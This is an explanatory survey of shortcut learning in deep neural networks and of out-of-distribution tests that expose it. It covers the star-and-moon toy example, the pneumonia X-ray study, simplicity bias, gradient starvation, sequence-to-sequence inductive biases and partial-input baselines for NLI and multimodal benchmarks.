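# Out-of-distribution tests that expose dataset-specific shortcuts in deep learning models

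## What a dataset-specific shortcut is and why a random test split misses it

A deep learning model is a network of simple units, arranged in layers, that learns a task by adjusting the connections between those units until its answers fit a set of examples. Fitting the examples does not show which rule the network has learned. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, and it did very well on new pictures of the same kind. But in all of these pictures, the stars were at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were at the top left or bottom right. The network had learned to sort by position, so it did no better than guessing on pictures where position no longer matched shape.

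A network's training data are the examples it learns from. Researchers usually split their examples at random, train the network on one part and test it on the other. Because the split is random, both parts come from the same distribution, and the test is called an i.i.d. test ("independent and identically distributed"). An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples that differ systematically from the training data, such as pictures with moons at the top right. The intended rule is the way of solving the task that the designers had in mind and expect to hold beyond their dataset, which here is to go by shape. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails where a regularity of that data no longer holds. Going by position is a dataset-specific shortcut because the link between corners and shapes exists only in this collection of pictures.

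Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, put the idea in symbols. Write L_in for a rule's average error on data from the training distribution and L_out for its average error on some other distribution. A shortcut s, compared with the intended rule r\*, then satisfies

L_in(s) ≈ L_in(r\*) and L_out(s) ≫ L_out(r\*).

Checking the second condition requires data from outside the training distribution, so nobody can identify a shortcut from that distribution alone. Other formal definitions exist, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has not yet agreed on one.

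Geirhos and colleagues place shortcuts within four classes of decision rule, each lying inside the one before:

1. All possible rules, most of them useless. "Answer *star* if the picture contains a white pixel" is one, since moons contain white pixels too.
2. Rules that give the right answers on the training data.
3. Rules that also give the right answers on an i.i.d. test. Going by shape qualifies, and so does going by position. So does counting white pixels, because the moons in these pictures are smaller than the stars.
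4. The intended rule, which goes on working in OOD tests.

A shortcut is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test but fails an OOD test. An overfitted network, by contrast, has fitted accidents of its particular training examples, in the extreme case by memorising them, so it makes mistakes on new examples from the same source. An i.i.d. test is made of such examples, so it catches overfitting. It misses the position rule because the stars and moons are in the same places in the test pictures as in the training pictures.

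### A worked example with four cells

The rising diagonal runs from bottom left to top right, and the falling diagonal runs from top left to bottom right. Two shapes and two diagonals make four kinds of picture, and the training data contains two of them.

| Picture | In training? | Shape rule answers | Position rule answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star on rising diagonal | yes | star | star |
| Moon on falling diagonal | yes | moon | moon |
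| Star on falling diagonal | no | star | moon |
| Moon on rising diagonal | no | moon | star |

A random split draws its test pictures from the first two rows, where both rules score 100%. On the two missing cells, the shape rule still scores 100% and the position rule scores 0%. On a test with equal numbers of pictures from all four cells, the shape rule scores 100% and the position rule scores 50%. Guessing would also score 50%, so testing on the missing cells alone is more informative, because a network that gets every picture there wrong is following the position rule, not guessing.

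A larger i.i.d. test does not help. A test can distinguish two rules only by examples on which they disagree, and this dataset has none, whether the test has a hundred pictures or a million. Real datasets usually contain some exceptions, but if one picture in a hundred broke the pattern, the position rule would still score 99%, however large the test, and most people would attribute the missing 1% to noise.

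*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut as a rule that is shorter to state than the intended one and agrees with it on the whole training domain, so the two cannot be distinguished using observations from that domain. In one of its examples, the intended rule checks whether two points in a graph lie on the same cycle, exactly half the cycle apart. Checking only whether the points are connected gives the same answers on all the training inputs.

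Testing on the missing cells exposes only the position rule. Counting white pixels remains a candidate shortcut, meaning a regularity that a model could be using, though no test has yet shown that it does. If the moons stay smaller than the stars, a model that counts white pixels scores 100% on all four cells. Geirhos and colleagues suggest exposing this shortcut with a test set in which object size varies at random.

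The same layout works for less artificial tasks. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, used it to test robot controllers that take in camera images and a written instruction. In one set of experiments, the training data held two tasks, each with its own camera viewpoint, and the OOD test swapped the viewpoints. The intended controller follows the instruction, while the shortcut controller does the task that usually went with that viewpoint. A low success rate alone would not distinguish a robot that ignored its instructions from a clumsy one, so Gerigk and colleagues counted how often the robot completed the instructed task on the swapped pairs and how often it went for the other one. In this set-up, they recorded a shortcut when the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl.

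### The pneumonia detector

In medicine, the regularity can be invisible to the people who collected the data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from two American institutions, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones. They scored the networks by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random pneumonia case above a random case without pneumonia (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network trained on both institutions' images reached 0.931 on held-out images from those institutions and 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana. On the two-institution test, a model that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients only by institution reached 0.861.

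Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which institution an image came from, and it was right on 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Part of the signal was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view. Removing the token would not have hidden an image's origin, because most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify it.

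The original figures suggest that the model learned more about pneumonia than Geirhos and colleagues imply in their retelling, where it predicts reasonably well without learning much about the disease. When Zech and colleagues scored the joint network on each institution separately, recognizing the institution could not help it, yet it still reached 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The Indiana score is similar, though it rests on only 39 pneumonia cases. So the network seems to have had a moderate ability to detect pneumonia at all three institutions, and to have scored higher only when the test mixed Mount Sinai and NIH. Trained networks often combine an intended rule with a shortcut like this. The four classes of rule are useful, but they make the distinction look more all-or-nothing than it is.

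The best evidence that the difference in pneumonia rates inflated the internal score is an experiment in which Zech and colleagues set those rates themselves. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, always with 5% pneumonia overall. With 5% at both institutions, the network scored 0.739 on the mixed internal test and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641, so the worse detector scored higher on the i.i.d. test. Zech and colleagues point out that overfitting cannot explain this, since every score came from images kept out of training.

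### Systematic solutions and compositionality

The two missing cells of the star and moon table are held-out combinations. Each part occurs in training (there are stars, and there are shapes on the falling diagonal), but the pairing does not. Language has far more parts to pair. Lake and Baroni (2018) give an example with an invented verb in *Generalization without Systematicity*. A person who learns what "to dax" means can immediately understand "dax twice" or "sing and dax". "Twice" means doing an action and then doing it again, and the same rule applies to any action.

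Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, calls a rule of this kind systematic, because it applies in the same way to everything of the right type. A systematic solution to a task uses such rules for new combinations as well as old ones. Compositionality is the closely related property that the meaning of a whole depends only on its parts and the way they combine. A learner without any of this could still produce the same actions as the rule for "walk twice" and "run twice" by storing an action sequence for each. It would have no stored sequence for "dax twice", which the rule also covers.

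The worry behind the example predates deep learning. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that no native English speaker knows how to say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book might well have such a gap, since one can learn any part of a phrase book without the rest. They argued that speakers have no such gaps because sentences and thoughts are made of parts that can change places. The neural networks of the time had no such parts built in, so nothing in their design explained why a network that handled one sentence should handle the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a network of that kind.

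Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, summarise the critics' two main replies: specialised networks can be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed, and people can be less systematic. Lake and Baroni (2023) offered evidence for both in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They taught 25 people a few words of an invented language through 14 examples, then tested them on new instructions. The answers matched the rules 80.7% of the time, so "immediately understands" is somewhat idealised even for humans. A network trained on a long stream of small invented languages did about as well, and Lake and Baroni declared the challenge met.

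Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) disagree in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. They gave the best-performing version of that network 100 randomly generated queries in the same kind of language, varying which word stood for which colour. It answered 51 queries correctly under every assignment of words to colours, and 25 under none. They also argue that good behaviour would not have been enough to meet the challenge. In a language with only four sentences, a list of all four would produce flawless behaviour without explaining why a speaker who knows one sentence should know the others.

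That second objection matters a great deal for a theory of mind but less for a tester, who only needs to ask whether the network correctly handles combinations it cannot have stored. Recent answers are mixed. Griffiths and colleagues judge the gap between networks and people to be "smaller than ever before", and point to large language models that combine concepts unlikely to have appeared together in training. But *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) still finds limits in networks trained to be compositional.

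Research on sequence-to-sequence models and on emergent communication has studied this question in especially controlled experiments. A sequence-to-sequence model reads one sequence and produces another, as in translation, usually with one sub-network that reads the input and another that writes the output. In Lake and Baroni's 2018 experiments, such models had to turn commands in a miniature language called SCAN into sequences of actions. Emergent communication is the study of codes that networks develop when researchers reward them for solving a task together. Baroni describes a typical game in which a sender network encodes the properties of some objects in a message of discrete symbols, and a receiver network has to reconstruct the objects from the message.

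### The intended rule is the tester's choice

Shape is the right answer in the star and moon pictures only because the designers intended it to be. If they had wanted a detector of diagonals, position would be the intended rule, shape would be the shortcut, and the two rules would swap scores on the missing cells. Geirhos and colleagues write that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder", even if people often have clear expectations. They therefore require a good OOD test to have a well-defined intended solution. White noise is out of distribution for a network trained on photographs, but no answer the network gives could be right or wrong.

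The tester therefore has to state the rule before running the test. The training data fits both rules, so almost any pattern of answers on the missing cells can be defended afterward as a reasonable reading of the task. Gerigk and colleagues wrote down both policies in advance, one that depends on the instruction and one that depends on the irrelevant visual cue, and could then score each robot against both.

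Stating the intended rule also helps testers catch regularities that hold beyond one dataset. Zech and colleagues mention the chest tubes used to treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The tubes often appear in the NIH images labelled with that condition, so a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. X-rays from another hospital might not reveal the problem, because doctors there insert tubes too. The network would then fail on untreated patients in an emergency department, who need it most. A tester who had written down "detect a collapsed lung before treatment" would know to look for X-rays without tubes.

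## Why trained networks settle on shortcuts

The star and moon pictures fit at least three rules, which classify by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels. Which rule a network learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to learn some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Geirhos and colleagues use the term for all the assumptions built into a model, including its architecture. Their toy network was fully connected, so each unit in its first layer had a separate connection to every pixel and could treat a white pixel at the top right differently from one at the top left. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, would not have taken the position shortcut.

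D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models that do about equally well on an i.i.d. test. One of their examples is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model with transmission rate β and an infectious period of D days, early cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the first weeks of data can be used to estimate only that difference. Growth is 0.2 a day with β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also with β = 0.7 and D = 2. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first case and under 5% in the second.

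Deep networks have millions of free parameters. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, changing only the random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting weights. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard test barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated pictures.

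The random seed can also affect how much a model relies on a particular shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT from scratch five times, then fine-tuned each version 20 separate times to judge how similar two sentences are. They checked whether the models rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. Across the models, the correlation between this gender association and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On the ordinary test, all the models scored between 0.87 and 0.90.

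D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the best possible i.i.d. score requires the shortcut. In their example, doctors had drawn surgical ink around the skin lesions they judged to be cancerous, perhaps using evidence that the photograph does not show, so a model that ignored the ink would score lower. The pneumonia detector seems to be a structural case too, since the hospital was a clue to a patient's risk that the network could not get from the lungs. The stars and moons are a case of underspecification, because a network that sorted them by shape would score just as well. One would expect every copy of a network to have the same defect in a structural case, while copies from an underspecified procedure can differ.

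### Simplicity bias

Underspecification explains only why networks can learn shortcuts. One explanation for why they so often do is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Researchers had mostly cited this bias to explain why networks do well on new data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined it precisely and showed its drawbacks. They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. The boundary needs one piece if positive examples lie on one side of zero and negative examples on the other, and four if the two classes alternate in five bands, or "slabs".

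In one dataset, each example had 50 features, any one of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. One feature was simple, and the other 49 were more complex "five-slab" features. After training, Shah and colleagues scrambled features by swapping in values from other examples. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all 49 complex features changed none of their answers. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy using the complex ones, so those features were not too hard to learn.

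Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks on pictures that each showed a handwritten digit above a photograph, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. All four networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

In one experiment, networks could use either a simple feature that was right only 95% of the time or seven-slab features that were always right. They relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on an i.i.d. test, although any one of the seven-slab features would have given them 100%. Networks can therefore learn a shortcut even when it is less accurate on the training distribution than other available features.

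Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the effect for networks with one hidden layer, on data with one linear and one three-slab feature. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) pointed out that earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They supplied a definition and established the bias for one-hidden-layer networks. It is still a conjecture that the bias is as extreme in large networks trained on natural data.

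### One gradient step by hand

A model simple enough to work out by hand shows how training can favor the less reliable of two features. Logistic regression computes a score z = w_A·x_A + w_B·x_B and predicts that the label y is +1 if z is positive and −1 if it is negative. Feature A is either 3 or −3, and its sign matches the label in 95% of examples. Feature B is either 1 or −1, and its sign always matches. So y·x_A is 3 in 95% of examples and −3 in the rest, while y·x_B is always 1.

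Training minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−yz)) by gradient descent. With step size η, each step changes a weight by

Δw = η × average of (p·y·x), where p = 1/(1 + e^(yz)).

Here p is the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong answer, so examples that it already gets right with confidence hardly count. With both weights at zero, p is 1/2 for every example. The first step gives

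- w_A = η × 1/2 × (0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3) = 1.35η
- w_B = η × 1/2 × 1 = 0.5η

A's weight is 2.7 times B's. Each feature's contribution to the score is its weight times its size, which gives 4.05η for A and 0.5η for B, a ratio of 8.1 to 1. This ratio is larger because size affects both the gradient and the score. Where the features conflict, the model predicts according to A and gets the answer wrong.

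Later steps correct this. With η = 1, p is now about 0.01 for the examples on which A is right and about 0.97 for the 5% on which A is wrong. That 5% now dominates the gradient, so the second step lowers w_A by about 0.12 and raises w_B by about 0.06. After about 23 steps, B outweighs A. Shah and colleagues cite proofs that a linear network, trained on data that a straight boundary can separate, converges to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. In this case, that classifier uses only B.

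But this correction comes entirely from the examples where A is wrong. If A is never wrong in training, y·x_A is 3 and y·x_B is 1 in every example, and every step adds to the two weights in the ratio 3 to 1. A's contribution to the output stays nine times B's however long training lasts, and the maximum-margin classifier has the same ratio. No training error lowers A's weight relative to B's, so the model follows A the first time the two disagree. Adding training examples on which they disagree would produce such errors.

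Even the exceptions may not make a large network rely on B, because it can memorise them, whereas the two-weight model can fit them only by relying on B. Memorisation may have occurred in the experiment with the 95% feature, where Shah and colleagues' networks got between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples right but only about 95% of the test examples.

### Gradient starvation

When A always predicts the label correctly, it also slows the learning of B, because the gradient shrinks as the model fits the examples using A. After one step with η = 1, the score is already 5 in the right direction and p has fallen to 0.007. Without A, the score would be 0.5 and p would be 0.38, so the next increase in B's weight would be 56 times as large.

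Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this gradient starvation, with frequent features starving rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned it into a definition. Let s_i be the strength of feature i and z_j\* the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j\*/d(s_i²) < 0,

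so that strengthening i leaves the network responding less to j. They proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength are coupled in training, for very wide networks trained with the same loss function as in the worked example.

In their simplest demonstration, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. When the researchers moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line could separate them, the network used only the points' horizontal position. Neither longer training nor the usual methods of preventing overfitting restored the curved boundary.

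Pezeshki and colleagues also trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, of which only 0.85% showed blond men. Its accuracy was 94.6% on average but only 40.4% on its worst group, the blond men. Adding a penalty on large scores, which stops a network from becoming very confident based on one feature, raised that figure to 83.2%. This supports the starvation account, though they had to tune the penalty separately for each hair colour.

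Their Colored MNIST experiment is weaker evidence. In it, the network classifies handwritten digits as low or high, and each digit has a colour that usually goes with its label. An ordinarily trained network scored 23.7% when the test reversed the link between colour and label. But colour matched the training label in about 85% of cases, and shape in only 75%, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. The best possible classifier for that training data would also follow colour whenever the two conflict, which makes this closer to what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure.

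Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that learns to follow the arrows gets every position in the book right, so it has no errors left from which to learn chess. They add that starvation can be useful, because if the arrows also appeared in every future game, ignoring everything else would protect the network from overfitting.

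### Predictivity and availability

In the worked example, feature A had two properties, its 95% reliability and its size. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) object in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that "strength" in the starvation theory mixes the two. They call the first predictivity, how reliably a feature indicates the label, and the second availability, how easily a network can extract the feature from the input.

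To vary predictivity and availability separately, Hermann and colleagues built inputs from two hidden values, one for the shortcut and one for the intended ("core") feature. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label. They controlled availability mainly by multiplying the feature by a larger or smaller number before mixing it into the input. Because the two features were correlated, even the statistically best classifier would have used the shortcut to some extent. They therefore measured how much more each network relied on the shortcut than that classifier did, and called the excess the network's shortcut bias.

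When both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was correct only 85% of the time but 64 times as available, they still relied more on it, and deeper networks did so more strongly. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, the image network ResNet-18 also relied too heavily on the larger object, even when it was the less reliable one. This may help explain why networks so often rely on the background, which usually fills more of a picture than the object does. In photographs of birds on land or water, shrinking the background or removing its colour made a network more accurate on birds in the "wrong" surroundings.

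Hermann and colleagues also derived how availability and predictivity trade off in a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which make the network nonlinear by outputting zero for negative inputs. Such a network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a·μ, where a is the feature's availability and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. Taken literally, the formula means that the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature is about 1.24 times as available as the other. They found no availability bias in linear networks.

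*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) qualifies that last result. Like Hermann and colleagues, Lim, Kim and Moon use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a mathematical description of how very wide networks learn. The NTK divides learning into separate directions. With learning rate η, the error in direction i shrinks as e^(−ηλ_i·t) over time t, so the network learns directions with large eigenvalues λ_i first. For a linear network on clustered data, features shared by large clusters have large eigenvalues. If most waterbird photos in a dataset have water in the background, the network learns "water" early.

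Learning a feature early would not matter if the others caught up, but Lim and colleagues show that they may not. When the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and the network minimises squared error, its score at the centre of cluster k ends up with the size

π_k·m_k² / (V + π_k·m_k²),

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, m_k is the distance of its centre from zero, and V is the average variance within clusters. The correct score is 1. If V is zero, every cluster reaches 1 and its share of the data makes no difference. If V is 0.1 and m_k is 1, a cluster with 45% of the data reaches 0.82 and one with 5% reaches only 0.33. Hermann and colleagues had assumed a very small variance, which Lim and colleagues call risky because real data are scattered. The two results are not flatly contradictory, though, since one concerns the scale of a feature and the other the number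 of examples that have it.

Lim and colleagues also dispute a common explanation, that shortcuts persist because training pushes networks toward the maximum margin. They analysed the penalty on large scores that had helped with the blond men. As the penalty grows, the linear network's decision boundary approaches the one it would learn from squared error, and that boundary still favours the shortcut. So limiting the network's confidence does not by itself remove the bias.

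They then moved to ResNet-18 and real photographs. Using an NTK-based measure of availability, they found that the labels the network followed were more available than the true ones. However, they identified those labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the experiment confirms a shortcut after the fact but does not show that the measure could have predicted it. They also report that the measure can miss one shortcut when a stronger one is present.

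### What sequence-to-sequence models do with ambiguous data

The experiments so far compare features of a fixed input. In a sequence-to-sequence task, the rivals are whole procedures, such as counting and memorising. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, trained models on so few examples that several procedures fitted perfectly, then looked at what the models did with new inputs. They used four tasks:

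- **Count or memorise.** The only training example maps a string of *l* a's to *l* b's. Given a different number of a's, a model that counts produces the same number of b's, while one that memorises still produces *l*.
- **Add or multiply.** The only example maps *l* a's to 2*l* b's. For *m* a's, the answer could be 2*m* (multiply), *m* + *l* (add) or 2*l* (memorise).
- **Hierarchical or linear.** In four training examples, such as aaaabaaaa → b, the output is the middle symbol, which is also the fifth. Longer and shorter inputs separate the two rules.
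- **Compose or memorise.** Each of 40 input symbols has its own output symbol. For some of them, training also shows that "thrice" before the symbol repeats its output three times. For the others, a model could apply "thrice" or ignore it.

The experiments compared three architectures: an LSTM, a convolutional network and a Transformer. The LSTM reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory. It was trained both with and without attention, a mechanism for looking back at particular input symbols. The convolutional network applies filters to short stretches of the sequence, and the Transformer relies on attention throughout.

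Their first measure was the share of 100 random seeds that followed a rule perfectly on all the new inputs. It is easy to interpret, but says nothing about a model that follows a rule imperfectly. Their second measure, description length, covers those cases as well. Imagine that a sender knows all the inputs and outputs, a receiver knows only the inputs, and both have identical copies of a learner M. The sender transmits the outputs in turn, and both copies train on each one before the next. An output that the learner considers likely takes a short message, and a surprising one takes a long message. The total length for a dataset D of k examples is

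L_M(D) = −Σ log p_{M_{t−1}}(y_t | x_t) + c, summed from t = 2 to k.

Here p is the probability that the learner, trained on the first t − 1 examples, gives to the next output. The constant c is the contribution of the first output, which is the same for every rule. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An output with probability 0.99 adds 0.01 nats, and one with probability 0.001 adds 6.9.

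To compare two rules, Kharitonov and Chaabouni measured the code length needed to send the training examples and then the outputs that each rule would give for new inputs. The learner is biased towards the rule with the shorter total length. A short total means that the learner already follows the rule or learns it from very few examples.

The table gives their average description lengths in nats for *l* = 40 in the counting task, *l* = 20 in the arithmetic task, and 36 examples of "thrice" in the last task.

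| Task | Rule | LSTM | LSTM with attention | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count or memorise | count | 0.0 | 7.8 | 660.7 | 116.3 |
| | memorise | 97.5 | 121.5 | 0.0 | 11.1 |
| Add or multiply | add | 25.4 | 30.3 | 318.1 | 38.8 |
| | multiply | 0.3 | 1.4 | 346.2 | 50.6 |
| | memorise | 57.3 | 58.8 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Hierarchical or linear | hierarchical | 31.0 | 26.3 | 202.6 | 4.8 |
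| | linear | 61.8 | 57.2 | 0.0 | 35.0 |
| Compose or memorise | compose | 42.7 | 62.3 | 1.4 | 147.8 |
| | memorise | 38.6 | 70.9 | 49.9 | 6.4 |

From a single example, at least 99% of the LSTMs learned to count and at least 94% learned to double, while the convolutional networks and Transformers memorised the output in both tasks. On the nested strings, every convolutional network took the fifth symbol, but 69% of the Transformers took the middle one. The convolutional networks usually applied "thrice" to new symbols, but the Transformers ignored it. The LSTM without attention had no significant bias in the "thrice" task.

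The amount of data changed some of these results. With a training example of only 10 symbols, LSTMs were biased towards memorising instead of counting. In the arithmetic task, 95% of the LSTMs without attention added when *l* was 10, and 94% multiplied when *l* was 20. With 6 examples of "thrice" instead of 36, even the convolutional networks were biased towards memorising.

Model settings mattered less often. Across 136 combinations of architecture and size, Kharitonov and Chaabouni saw the favoured rule change only three times. In one important case, Transformers with a much larger embedding, the list of numbers that represents each symbol, became biased towards composing. Without dropout, which switches off random units during training, LSTMs tended towards memorising in several tasks. Kharitonov and Chaabouni think this explains why McCoy and colleagues (2020), who used little dropout,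 had found LSTMs following the linear rule.

They also applied both measures to the SCAN commands, with "jump" appearing in training only on its own. LSTMs and Transformers got almost none of the new "jump" commands right, but the LSTM without attention and the Transformer had not adopted the obvious shortcut of memorising the one output for "jump". For that LSTM, the correct answers had a description length of 8,300 nats, against 45,000 for the memorised output. The correct answers also had the shorter description length for the Transformer.

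### What this means for a tester

Features that are easy to extract are plausible shortcuts, even if they are not perfectly reliable. These include features that fill much of the input, occur in most examples or have a linear relation to the label. Shah and colleagues saw a network rely on a feature that was right 95% of the time instead of others that were always right, so a network may use a shortcut even when the training data contains a few exceptions to it. If the data contains no exceptions, the network may still rely on the shortcut after longer training.

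When the shortcut and intended features conflict, a network can fail for two reasons. It may never have learned the intended feature, as when Shah and colleagues scrambled the complex features and saw no effect. Or it may have learned the feature but given it too little weight, as with feature B in the worked example. Testing with the shortcut feature removed or held neutral, for instance with grey digits instead of coloured ones, helps distinguish these causes.

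Findings conflict on whether testing one trained network is enough. Shah and colleagues found the same extreme bias toward simple features across architectures and suggest that the same features are simple for different networks. If so, results from one network could apply to many. But D'Amour and colleagues found large differences between networks trained with different random seeds, and Kharitonov and Chaabouni found that what is simple for a Transformer can be very hard for an LSTM. A plausible explanation is that almost every network relies on a feature that is far easier to learn than the rest, but architecture and seed matter more when features are closer in difficulty. Shah and colleagues made their simple features very simple. Testers working with a real dataset seldom know how much the features differ in difficulty, so it is safer to train with several seeds and repeat the test for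 each architecture.

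## Finding candidate shortcuts before building the test

An OOD test can break only a regularity that somebody has thought of or a tool has found, so testers start by listing candidate shortcuts. Some come from knowing how the data was collected, as with the two hospitals' X-rays. To find others, testers can train a model on a part of the input that shouldn't be enough to predict the label, count how often features occur with each label, or use software that proposes cues and checks them.

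### Training on part of the input

A partial-input baseline is a model that sees only a part of each example that should not be enough to solve the task. If it scores well anyway, that part contains clues the designers did not intend. To use one, researchers choose a part, remove the rest of every training and test example, train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and test it on the reduced test set (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019, *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*).

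The best-known case is natural language inference. A model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The label depends on how the sentences relate, so it should not be predictable from the hypothesis alone. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained a small language model on SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 such pairs. The model scored 89.4% when given both sentences. The same architecture trained on the hypotheses alone scored 61.6%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

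The finding goes back to two papers from 2018. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues reached 67% accuracy on SNLI with a simple text classifier that was given no premises. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets, and on six it beat always predicting the most common label. On one dataset it scored 86.6%, above the best published result for models given both sentences.

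Gururangan and colleagues traced the clues, which they call annotation artefacts, to the way people had written the data. Crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Many seem to have developed habits, such as replacing "dog" with "animal" for a true sentence, inventing a purpose for a possible one and adding a negation for a false one. Román Jaimes counted 1,784 occurrences of "nobody is", all in contradictions. The instructions probably encouraged some of these patterns, because their example of a true sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are both among the five words most closely tied to entailment.

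Training the baseline matters because an existing model's score shows only what that model can already answer. Many testers of models that handle images still use an existing model and simply remove the image. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts*, split a benchmark's questions into five parts, trained a language model on the text of four and scored it on the fifth, rotating until they had scored every question. On VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding of videos, training raised the text-only score from 24.7% to 42.7%. Over half of the counting questions had the answer 2, a pattern a model could learn from the text alone.

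Their method also helps separate dataset patterns from background knowledge. GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a knowledge-heavy benchmark, without seeing the images. But training on MMMU's text barely changed the smaller model's score, so Brown and colleagues attribute most of GPT-4o's success to knowledge from pretraining. Being able to answer without the images still undermines MMMU as a test of vision, but changing the distribution of answers would not fix this.

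### What a partial-input score leaves open

A high partial-input score shows that a cue exists, but a model with the full input may not use it. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set by whether their hypothesis-only classifier labelled each example correctly. The best full-input model they tested scored 93.4% on the examples the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. That is plausible, but the examples the classifier got wrong could also be harder for other reasons.

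In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested more directly whether models use the premise. They took examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premise to change the correct label while keeping the hypothesis the same. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise set in a green field but follows from one set in the Sahara. On 300 edited SNLI examples, RoBERTa, which was given the full input, averaged about 73% accuracy, against 16% for a word-based model, so RoBERTa was mostly using the premise. However, its accuracy was 91% on the ordinary test and only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment, so the artefacts may still have had some influence.

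Whether a model uses a cue can depend on its training. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined a benchmark in which a language-model judge must find the step at which an AI agent went wrong. The benchmark's designers had planted one error in each run. In one agent system, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the planted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. Judges fine-tuned on this data scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added task-related reasoning after the error. Judges without that fine-tuning lost at most 9 points.

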